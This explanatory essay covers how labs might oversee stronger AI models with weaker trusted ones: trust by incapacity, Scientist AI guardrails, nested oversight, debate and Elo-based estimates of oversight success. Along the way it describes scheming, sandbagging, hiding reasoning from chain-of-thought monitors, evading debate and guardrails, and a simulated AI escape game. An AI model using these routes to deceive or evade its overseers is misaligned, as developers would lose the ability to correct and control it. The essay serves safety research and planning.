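# Capability parity between trusted and untrusted AI models, and what it means for safety strategy

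## What are trusted and untrusted models, and why does a gap open between them?

Many plans for using powerful AI safely pair a strong model that its developers do not fully trust with a weaker one that they do. The weaker model checks, trains or limits the stronger one. It can do this only as far as it can follow what the stronger model is doing, so these plans depend a good deal on the gap in ability between the two.

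Anthropic, for example, uses its own Claude models to write a "large majority" of its production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's strongest model was one known only as Model 2, which researchers there used to write software and automate engineering work. Two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, read through records of what the company's internal models had done, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's disclosures. An older model could therefore be reading research code by Model 2 that it would have struggled to write itself.

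People cannot do all of this reading themselves. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to go through the evidence, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The investigators were then unsure how to tell whether the AI reading the transcripts was giving them a true account of the agents.

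### The terms

An overseer is a model or person that checks, grades or limits another model's work. A model is trusted if there is good evidence that it is not working against its developers, and untrusted if that evidence is missing. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the untrusted model and the strongest trusted model available to oversee it. Capability parity means that this gap is near zero on the tasks that matter for oversight.

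The main fear about an untrusted model is scheming, which means strategically pursuing misaligned aims (aims its developers did not intend) while hiding them. Scheming takes some ability, and *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke's talk on tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, lists what a model needs. It must have a goal and be able to pursue it coherently. It must know enough about its situation to recognise that its developers did not intend the goal and would interfere if it pursued the goal openly. It must then put these facts together and act on them. A related behaviour is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A model that sandbags on a test looks weaker than it is, which is a problem for anyone who wants to trust models because they are weak.

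### Trust by incapacity

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI that may be misaligned, nevertheless recommended that basis for trust in 2023. He imagined a developer who wants to train and use powerful models safely even if some of them are schemers. He thought the chance that scheming would become a notable problem before AI made human work obsolete was under 50%, but still high enough to plan for. The developer therefore has to work out which models might be scheming.

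The obvious method is to watch how they behave. Against a capable schemer it fails, because a schemer that recognises a test has every reason to behave well until the test is over. Bayes' rule shows how little the developer learns:

odds of scheming after a pass = odds before × (chance that a schemer passes ÷ chance that an honest model passes)

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is scheming, honest models pass the test 99% of the time, and capable schemers pass 95% of the time. A pass lowers the suspicion to about 9.6%. A more realistic test would help if schemers found it harder to recognise, but Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* forecasts that the most capable models will increasingly realise when they are being evaluated, making the results less useful.

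Shlegeris's answer was to base trust on a model's inability to deceive. A model that cannot think a deception through is very unlikely to be carrying one out; the summary of his essay calls such a model "too dumb to pull that off". To test for this inability, he suggested a quiz on the strategic problems a deceptive model would face and on the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code a person reads before anyone runs it. Developers would train the model on some of the questions and score it on the rest. Because the questions have known answers, training should push the score up towards the model's real ability, which makes it hard for the model to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag". After talking to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, Shlegeris suspected that it would do fairly poorly on such a quiz.

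The more capable a model is, the less confident its developers can be that it lacks the abilities needed for scheming. Sorting models by tests of these abilities therefore leaves developers with strong untrusted models, weak and very cheap trusted models, and people, who are trusted but expensive. Shlegeris guessed that by the time AI makes labs move ten times faster, the untrusted models would be about as intelligent as humans and the trusted ones somewhat less intelligent.

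In simplified terms, the gap depends on two levels of ability. Let T be the level at which the incapacity argument stops holding, and F the level of the strongest model. While F is below T, the strongest model is itself trusted, so there is no gap. Once F passes T, the gap is roughly F − T, and if T stays fixed, every further improvement in the strongest model widens the gap by the same amount.

T is harder to find than the algebra makes it look. Shlegeris's quiz assumes that a schemer has to plan silently, within a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one fragment of text). Readers of the essay objected that a model trained by trial and error could learn to spread its planning over many passes. Shlegeris agreed that the argument holds only if developers avoid giving models scratchpads that people cannot read. Another reader pointed out that models learn from human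 writing, which includes many people pretending to be more loyal than they are, so a model might pick up deceptive habits that it could never have worked out for itself. These objections lower T, or at least make it less certain, but they don't provide any other reason to trust a model.

Another objection is that models should be sorted by their inclination to do harm rather than their ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, accepts that a model able to do harm poses some risk, but considers this a different order of risk from a model inclined to do harm, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This seems right, and it means that sorting by ability will class some cooperative models as untrusted. But sorting by inclination requires measuring it, and Apollo Research concedes that its own tests mix the ability to scheme with the tendency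 to do so in a way that is hard to separate. Until someone can separate them, inability to do harm remains the more cautious criterion for trust.

Anthropic also relies on it, at least in part. In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, Anthropic judged that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and was too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence for this. The judgment about goals depends on the one about deception, since a model skilled enough at deception could pass the same audits. Six months later, Opus 4.6 was monitoring stronger models, and the first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was still that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated those capabilities. It also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in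 his commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less so.

### A label for the evidence

Shlegeris used "trusted" to mean that people are sure a model is not treating them as adversaries, so the label depends on what developers know about the model. A strong model may be honest and still count as untrusted because nobody can show that it is honest. A model can also lose its trusted status without changing at all, if a new test reveals that it is better at deception than anyone thought. Shlegeris has since become less sure of the category. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, he calls it very messy to determine which models deserve the label, and doubts that the concept is robust enough to rely on when the stakes are high.

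A trusted model can also be a bad overseer. An old model reviewing Model 2's code may miss a flaw because the code is too difficult or because nothing in its training resembled that kind of flaw. Good evidence that the reviewer is not a schemer rules out only that it saw the flaw and deliberately kept quiet. In a note on what it would take to hand safety research over to AI, Lee (2026) therefore asks for competence at the specific task as well as the absence of scheming. Lee cites an experiment in which an automated auditor had to find three models that researchers had trained to commit sabotage. The auditor found all three when working with a human auditor but only one when working alone, and a lack of competence is enough to explain the two it missed.

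A copy of the strong model could review its work with equal ability, but whatever makes the original untrusted applies to the copy as well. Shlegeris used an analogy to explain this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so if one employee proposes something sensitive and another reviews it, even if the first is a spy, the second probably isn't. If exactly 1% were spies and the two people were independent, the chance that both were spies would be 1 in 10,000. Copies of one AI are not independent, because either none of them is scheming or all of them probably are. If the chance that the author is a schemer is 1%, the chance that the author and reviewer both are is also close to 1%, so the review adds almost no protection against betrayal.

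A model that reviews its own work may still catch many unintentional mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that every AI reviewer in that process is also Claude. Between June and September 2026, the share of changes that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%, even as the number of changes more than doubled. In paddo's own work, though, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. Those results come from one developer's logs, which don't show what a second review by Claude would have caught. They also concern bugs, which are much easier to measure than loyalty.

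### How strong will the best trusted models be?

If trust depends on a model's incapacity, the most useful trusted model a lab will ever have might not be much better than one it already has. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers the possibility that developers might be unable to build anything much more powerful than the models of May 2025 while staying confident that it was not scheming. Greenblatt thought this plausible, especially if powerful AI arrives soon, but predicted that the best trusted models would become a lot more capable. Opus 4.6, which came out about nine months later and was considerably stronger, supports that prediction for anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning about it.

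A low ceiling on the capability of trusted models would hurt other safety work as well as monitoring. Some safety experiments need a model that is not conspiring against the people running them, because a misaligned one could sabotage the work. Others need an aligned model as a baseline. To find out whether a technique can detect hidden misalignment, researchers may train subtle bad behaviour into a model and test whether the technique can tell the altered version from the original. If the original was already misaligned, the comparison is worthless, because the technique might correctly flag both versions and the researchers would score it as a failure.

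Trusted models also help researchers detect sandbagging. Abilities usually improve as models get larger, so it is suspicious if an ability levels off or gets worse at some scale. But researchers have to base the expected curve on models whose scores they believe. If the strongest of those models is weak, they must extrapolate a long way to judge a strong model.

Greenblatt had another reason, unrelated to trust, to care about models at the 2025 level. Once AI does most of the work of running experiments, computing power may become the scarce resource. Suppose an experiment needs 1 million forward passes of a frontier model, and an AI researcher uses 1,000 passes of thinking to set it up. Greenblatt estimated that it would be worth using ten times as much thinking, 10,000 passes, to find an equally valuable version that runs on a model needing a hundredth of the compute. The total compute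 would fall from 1,001,000 frontier-model passes to the equivalent of 20,000. Greenblatt acknowledged that real experiments will not shrink this neatly. Still, a large share of future safety research could take place on models no more capable than those of 2025, even if much stronger trusted ones exist.

### Two ways to close the gap

A developer who wants a smaller gap can make a trusted model stronger, or can find grounds to trust a strong one.

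Some models are trusted because they are too weak to scheme effectively. General training that makes such a model a better reviewer is likely to make it better at scheming too, and at some point it becomes too capable to trust for that reason. Most proposals therefore aim for narrower improvements. Lee expects the abilities of weaker models to stay uneven, and suggests training them specifically for oversight. An overseer might, for instance, audit many interactions and judge whether something is subtly wrong, whereas existing safeguards mostly filter single outputs. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes a plan at the research group Transluce to train a model on a large body of experiments about another model, so that it can answer questions such as when that model sandbags. Specialists like these would stay trusted as long as training made them better at spotting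 deception without making them much better at deceiving, but nobody has shown how far such training can go.

The alternative is to argue that a strong model could do harm but will not. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will eventually have to make this argument. Claims that a system is unable to cause harm fail once its abilities pass the relevant threshold. Claims that outside safeguards would stop it depend on human testers finding attacks at least as good as the system's own, and these claims become hard to defend once the system rivals human experts. Developers then need evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended, which could come from how they trained it, what goals it has learned, or perhaps methods that read its internal computation.

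Such evidence may not have to cover everything the model could do. Lee distinguishes full trust from scoped trust, which is confidence that a model will do one defined job honestly, such as checking for sabotage in research code. A selectively deceptive model could still behave well in every situation its developers test and badly in one they did not think of. Developers cannot test every situation, so Lee sees two options for them. They can run a broad enough set of tests and see whether good behaviour carries over from one to another, or they can make the model's surroundings hostile to scheming.

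## Which safety plans need a trusted model nearly as capable as the untrusted one?

A lab that cannot close the capability gap can still choose a safety plan that works with a weaker trusted model. Some plans fail once the trusted model falls slightly behind, some still work when the gap is wide, and a few do not use a trusted overseer.

Plans also differ in which abilities have to match. Checking work is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, compare this to the difference in computer science between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. An overseer might therefore be much weaker than a model in general but still able to check its work. But they also warn that some AI outputs may be too difficult for a person to evaluate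 at all.

| Plan | What a trusted model does | How small the gap must be | What goes wrong as it widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised AI research | Helps people check research by a stronger model | Small, mainly in checking | Research goes unchecked, or has to slow down |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Predicts whether an agent's action would cause harm | Near zero in predicting consequences | It misses harmful actions or blocks too many safe ones |
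| Oversight by the previous generation | Oversees the training of its successor | Small at each step | One bad step can spoil all later ones |
| Iterated amplification | Many copies answer parts of a hard question | Small between the team and the next model | Some questions cannot be split up |
| Debate | Can act as the judge | Near zero between debaters; the judge can be weaker | The judge cannot tell which side is right |
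| Weak-to-strong training | Labels examples for a stronger model | Can be large | The stronger model may learn its teacher's mistakes |
| Limits on what a model can do | Little or nothing | Can be large | Useful work may require more access |
| Machine-checked proof | Nothing; an ordinary program checks the proof | Any size | People may struggle to state what to prove |
| Halting development | Nothing, for models that nobody builds | Any size | The gap stops growing, but existing models remain |
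| Handing over safety research | Does the research itself | Zero: the strongest model must be trusted | Nobody can catch a betrayal |

### Supervised research before a handover

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt proposes that labs get large amounts of safety research from AIs they supervise but do not trust, use it to build AIs they can trust, and then hand the work over to those AIs. Greenblatt expects supervision to stop working once AIs are capable enough, so a lab cannot stay in the supervised stage forever. During that stage, people and trusted models have to check the research for sabotage.

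Labs already use a lot of supervised AI labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own by mid-August 2026. When the AIs successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan that Greenblatt co-wrote, defines two levels of ability. C is the highest level at which a lab can still supervise a model effectively. H is the lowest level at which a model could take over AI research and safety work if it were also aligned. If C is at least as high as H, the lab can develop its models up to H, pause there, and use supervised labour to prepare the handover. If C is lower, the lab has to get from C to H with models that it can no longer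 supervise reliably. Better trusted models raise C, so the plan needs the gap between trusted and untrusted models to stay small only until the strongest model reaches H and the lab has finished preparing.

The roadmap recommends pausing at H even if the lab could supervise something smarter. It predicts that human understanding will be the bottleneck by then. For example, if researchers can properly check only ten results a week, a smarter model that produces a hundred still leaves them with only ten they can rely on.

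This plan therefore needs parity in the ability to check work more than in general ability. For research, though, checking the work may take almost as much general ability as doing it. A programmer can run a test to find out whether code works, but there is often no such test for whether an argument about AI safety is sound, so a reviewer may have to understand the problem almost as well as the author does.

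C can also fall while the trusted model stays the same. Labs often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that this is becoming less reliable (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The most advanced models can manipulate their chains of thought, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident labs are in their monitoring.

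### A guardrail trained to be honest

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a new kind of overseer called Scientist AI, a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain it, treating "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

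As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action that an untrusted agent proposed, using roughly this rule:

block the action if P(it violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rules) > threshold

The rule covers several readings because safety rules are often vague, and an agent could satisfy one reading while violating another. Scientist AI would also estimate how far off its own probabilities might be. If the threshold is 1%, and it puts the chance of a violation at 0.5% but with a margin of error that reaches 3%, a cautious guardrail would block the action.

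Bengio says that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It probably doesn't need to be, because it has to predict what an action will do but doesn't have to come up with the action. A guardrail for a self-driving car would need to understand traffic and not much else. For an agent that writes research code, however, predicting harm takes much the same expertise as writing the code.

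An agent also chooses which actions to propose. If a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that causes harm only by accident will rarely get past it, but a hostile agent capable enough to work out which action the guardrail would miss could propose that one. Blocking every uncertain action would help only if the guardrail's margins of error were accurate, and they are likely to be least accurate for actions it doesn't understand. Blocking these actions would also make the agent less useful, which is part of the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost usefulness from making a system safe.

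Scientist AI has one big advantage over the trusted models in the previous section: its trustworthiness is supposed to come from its training, not from being weak. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announces a mathematical argument that this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model. Training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers on the world, so it gives the model no reason to manipulate anyone. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden agenda would make the model's theories longer, and that each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability. Ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less likely.

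If the argument is right, a stronger Scientist AI would be no harder to trust than a weak one, and developers could build one as capable as the best agents. But the argument rests on assumptions that LawZero still wants to test by experiment. It also covers only hidden goals, not unintended mistakes, which a guardrail will make more often if it is less capable than the agent.

Money is then the main obstacle to parity. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models into guardrails. This would be much cheaper, but those models learned by imitating people, so developers would again have to worry about hidden goals.

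### Small steps between generations

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that people would be unable to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, run it on vast computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To make sure it could trust the first researcher, OpenAI would use other AIs to help evaluate its work during training. It would also search automatically for problems in the model's behaviour and internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

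This plan is appealing because people have to establish trust directly only once, in a system about as capable as they are. Each trusted generation can then oversee the next, so only the capability gap between successive generations matters.

Smaller gaps mean more steps, though, and each step can go wrong. If each step fails independently with probability q, the chance that all k steps succeed is (1 − q)^k. With ten steps and a 5% chance of failure at each, this is about 60%. Taking twenty steps half as large helps only if it cuts the chance of failure at each step by more than half. At 2.5% per step, the overall chance of success is still about 60%, while at 1% it rises to about 82%. Failures may not be independent, since a generation with a subtle flaw could pass it on to all its successors.

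OpenAI never gave the plan a proper trial. It had promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never received anything close to its 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The team's collapse is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities at the time, but only weak evidence about whether the method would have worked.

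OpenAI still pursues a version of the idea. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the superalignment team's original deadline, and says that such a system could also do alignment research. It admits that it does not yet know how to get safely from there to aligned AI that fully automates its own improvement.

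Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also suggest using each generation of models, once developers have aligned it, to judge the next. They assume that AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. This should keep each step manageable, but if AI speeds up research enough, several generations could follow one another within months, leaving people little time to check whether each step went well.

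Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds an overseer from many copies of the current model. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the answers. To evaluate a 100-page safety argument, for example, a person might ask ten copies to check ten pages each and an eleventh to check whether the parts fit together. Developers then train the model on the combined answers and repeat the process with the improved version.

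No single copy has to match the next model here, because the next model learns from the whole team. The method can keep the gap between teacher and student small as long as the team outperforms its members, which it will not always do. Some questions are hard to split, and Shah and colleagues point out that some good judgments rest on patterns that nobody can put into words. If no copy can see what is wrong with an argument, a hundred copies may not help.

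### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's answers, and a judge decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. It is the main focus of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge what AI produces. Ideally, a person would judge an answer as well as if they understood all the model's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to think.

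Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all. A second AI could look for a flaw and show a judge the few lines that contain it. The judge would then only have to decide whether those lines are a problem.

Debate can in theory deal with arguments far too large for the judge to read. Suppose a claim depends on ten others, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. At each level, one side picks the claim it thinks is false and the other side defends it, so the judge follows a single path of six claims. A dishonest debater does not know in advance which path its opponent will choose, so it has to be able to defend every part of its argument. In complexity theory terms, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle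 any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be much harder than those whose solutions are easy to check.

In debate, parity matters most between the two debaters, and using copies of one model provides it. Neither debater has to be trusted, because each is supposed to gain by exposing the other. The judge has to be trusted but can be much weaker than the debaters.

Debate works only if lying without getting caught is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have found ways for a dishonest debater to avoid getting caught, such as calling a claim true in one line of argument and false in another. Cross-examination deals with this by letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and then ask whether the claim is true. An inconsistent answer counts against the opponent. Nobody has solved a harder problem, in which an argument has many parts, one of them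 is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can then do no better than guess, even though the two are equally capable.

The judge also needs some minimum level of ability, and it is unclear whether people will have it when the debaters are far more capable than they are. The experiments Shah and colleagues review had mixed results. Debate sometimes helped judges who could see only short quotes from a text that the debaters had read in full. But in one set of experiments, when a weaker AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge for the answer directly. This is discouraging because a judge of superhuman AI will be worse at reasoning than the debaters, as well as less informed.

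Debate would be too expensive to use on everything a model does. Google DeepMind would have cheaper AI judges do most of the checking and pass difficult cases to more capable, more expensive ones. The cheaper judges are typically weaker than the model they oversee, and they can be much weaker as long as they are good at recognising the cases they cannot handle.

The company also has a plan in case all this fails to produce an aligned model. It would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. Using the previous generation as the judge is then less reassuring, because if training failed to align one model, it may have failed with its predecessor too.

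### Plans that tolerate a wide gap

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples for a stronger one, and developers try to get the stronger model to learn what the labels were meant to teach without copying the weaker model's mistakes. OpenAI's superalignment team published experiments on this in December 2023, with some success. Shah and colleagues caution that there is no good theory of how to guarantee that a model will generalise as intended. So although the training tolerates a wide capability gap, testing whether the stronger model learned the right lesson may not, because someone has to check its answers to questions that the weaker model could not answer.

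A lab can also limit a model's affordances, meaning what it can do once deployed, such as use the internet or run code. If the restriction holds, a model with no internet access cannot send an email, however clever it is, and the overseer does not need to understand what it is thinking. But a model that can only write research reports may still cause harm if people act on a bad one, so they need someone who can tell when a report is bad.

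With machine-checked proof, the untrusted model writes a formal proof that its work has some property, and a simple program verifies every step, so the capability gap between the trusted and untrusted models doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. People still have to state the property correctly, which is feasible for "this program never reads memory it shouldn't" and much harder for "this plan is good for humanity".

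Halting development stops the capability gap between trusted and untrusted models from growing. If a lab halts before its strongest model becomes capable of scheming, there is no gap. If it halts later, it still has to oversee the untrusted models it has already built, or stop using them. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards.

### Handing research over to the strongest model

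The main plan of many AI companies is to automate safety research, according to *Training AI to do alignment research*. In the fullest version of this plan, which Greenblatt calls deference, AIs would do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors and would also make the strategic decisions. The strongest model is itself trusted, so there is no weaker overseer and no capability gap between trusted and untrusted models. If that trust is misplaced, nobody is in a position to correct the mistake.

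Developers have to gather evidence that the model can be trusted before the handover, while they can still follow what it does. Redwood Research's essay therefore recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more intelligent than the best human experts. Such AIs are less likely to be schemers and easier for people to oversee. They could still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so each could do the equivalent of two and a half years of thinking in a month.

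These AIs have to be both honest and good at work that people cannot easily check, such as anticipating new safety problems. *Training AI to do alignment research* summarises an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of the plan, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Developers want AI to solve the alignment problem because they do not know how to solve it themselves, so a model they train to do the research may just learn to repeat their bad ideas.

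Greenblatt answers that the first AIs do not have to be perfect. If they are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, each generation will improve on the last. Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over less careful developers. But getting that good start is much of the difficulty. The roadmap that Greenblatt co-wrote assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and still calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

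A lab can reduce the risk through what Lee calls scoped trust, such as letting AIs run safety experiments while people still make the strategic decisions. Google DeepMind likewise treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main goal. Bengio wants labs to adopt much stricter standards, and told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design the next generation is the "most crazy, dangerous bet" they could make.

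A handover might also happen without anyone choosing it. The roadmap predicts that companies will want to keep people involved but will develop more capable models too quickly for people to keep up. People would remain nominally in charge, but AIs would make more and more of the decisions because nobody else could follow the work.

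## How quickly does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

Most of these plans assume that a weaker overseer will catch enough of what a stronger model gets wrong or hides. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this assumption fails as the capability gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed at a given gap.

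### Ratings for both sides

The method borrows Elo ratings from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A model that is good at spotting deception may be bad at deceiving, so each model got two ratings for every game: E_G for its play as the overseer and E_H for its play as the model under oversight. The overseer's chance of winning is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

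If the two ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%. Each additional 400-point gap divides the overseer's odds of winning by ten.

These ratings apply to one game only. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point lead there means voters are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

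They then assumed that a model's rating in a game, E, depends on its general ability, g, in this way:

- E = E_low if g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly and slightly more ability makes no difference
- E = E_low + m(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂, so each extra point of general ability adds m points in the game
- E = E_high if g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as anyone can

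One test of this used a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose. Ratings were roughly flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off once models found this perfect strategy.

The overseer and the model it oversees can have different slopes, so the gap in general ability alone does not determine each side's chance of winning. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and the overseen model then gains 400 points of general ability. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% if the overseen model's slope is 1, but only to 36% if that slope is 0.25.

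### The four games

Engels and colleagues tested up to 14 models in four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which other player is secretly the Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
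| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Code review | Spot a flaw that a model planted in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest score, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The judges' ratings improved with general ability on three of the four sets of questions, while the debaters' did not. If that continues, a lab could improve debate by finding a better judge, without worrying much about how persuasive the debaters have become.

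Mafia also favours the overseer as models improve, because the villagers gain more than the Mafia player does from the same increase in general ability. In code review, the success of planted flaws rose faster than the reviewers improved, but this was because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked at all. Reviewers found the working flaws of strong models no harder to spot than those of weak ones. The share of attempts that produce a working flaw cannot exceed 100%, so the steep rise probably has to level off.

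The estimates for a 400-point gap are also less solid than they look, because they come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap anyone could test was 274 points. In code review, even the strongest writers of flawed code did little better than 50% against the weakest reviewers, so the 10% estimate for the reviewer depends heavily on the line staying as steep at wider gaps.

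The direction of the results is more believable than the exact percentages. More capable overseers did better, but how much a stronger opponent reduced their performance varied a lot between games.

### One big step or several small ones?

The estimates in the table already assume the lab can divide the gap into smaller steps through nested oversight, in which each model, once trusted, oversees a slightly stronger one, as in OpenAI's superalignment plan. The earlier calculation for that plan assumed a chance of failure at each step, but Elo ratings make it possible to work out how that chance changes with the size of the step.

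Suppose that both slopes are 1, the total gap in general ability is D, and the lab divides it into n equal steps. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. At each step the overseen model is D/n points more capable in general, but the overseer gets back A points from the nature of the task. The overseer has to win every time, so

P(all n steps succeed) = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

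With a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Number of steps | Size of each step | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, two steps are much better than one. In a single step, it is still 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. In two steps, it is evenly matched in each game, so it has a 50% chance of winning each and a 25% chance of winning both. Four steps are better again, but eight are worse than four, because the overseer has to win every game and loses one in eleven even against a model exactly as capable as itself.

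Without an advantage, small steps do not help. They make each game easier, but the overseer never has better than an even chance in any of them, and having to win more games lowers its overall chance of success by more than the easier games raise it. Its best option is a single step, which succeeds 1% of the time.

Small steps are therefore useful only where the task favours the overseer, and even then the size of that advantage matters more than the number of steps. Raising the advantage from 400 to 800 points improves the best result from 33% to 88%. A lab would usually gain more from making the overseer's job easier, for instance by having the stronger model explain its work, than from dividing the same gap into more steps. For tasks that favour the overseer very strongly, the best step size settles at about 174 points.

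Engels and colleagues applied the same method to their four games. In Mafia, debate and the simulated escape, where the overseer's slope is steeper, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In code review, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, one step was best because the writers of flawed code eventually overtook the reviewers.

A lab would also have to repeat the process as it built new models. If each attempt fails 5% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance that the lab is still in control falls below half after 14 attempts, or seven years at two attempts a year. Engels and colleagues compare this sort of risk with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. None of the success rates in the tables comes close to meeting that limit.

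### Limits of the estimates

The models in these games deceived because the researchers told them to, and a model that schemes for reasons of its own might try harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the simulated escape so often that the researchers left the model out. Willingness to deceive also varied with the task in *DecepEval* (2026), which tested 2026 models. When given a reason to deceive, stronger models generally did so less often than weaker ones in tasks that involved using tools, but slightly more often in coding.

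The formula treats the steps as independent, which could make its estimate too low or too high. If some kinds of task are easy for every overseer, successes will tend to occur together, and the chance of winning every game will be higher than the formula predicts. But overseers may also inherit subtle flaws from the previous generation, which could make the chance lower.

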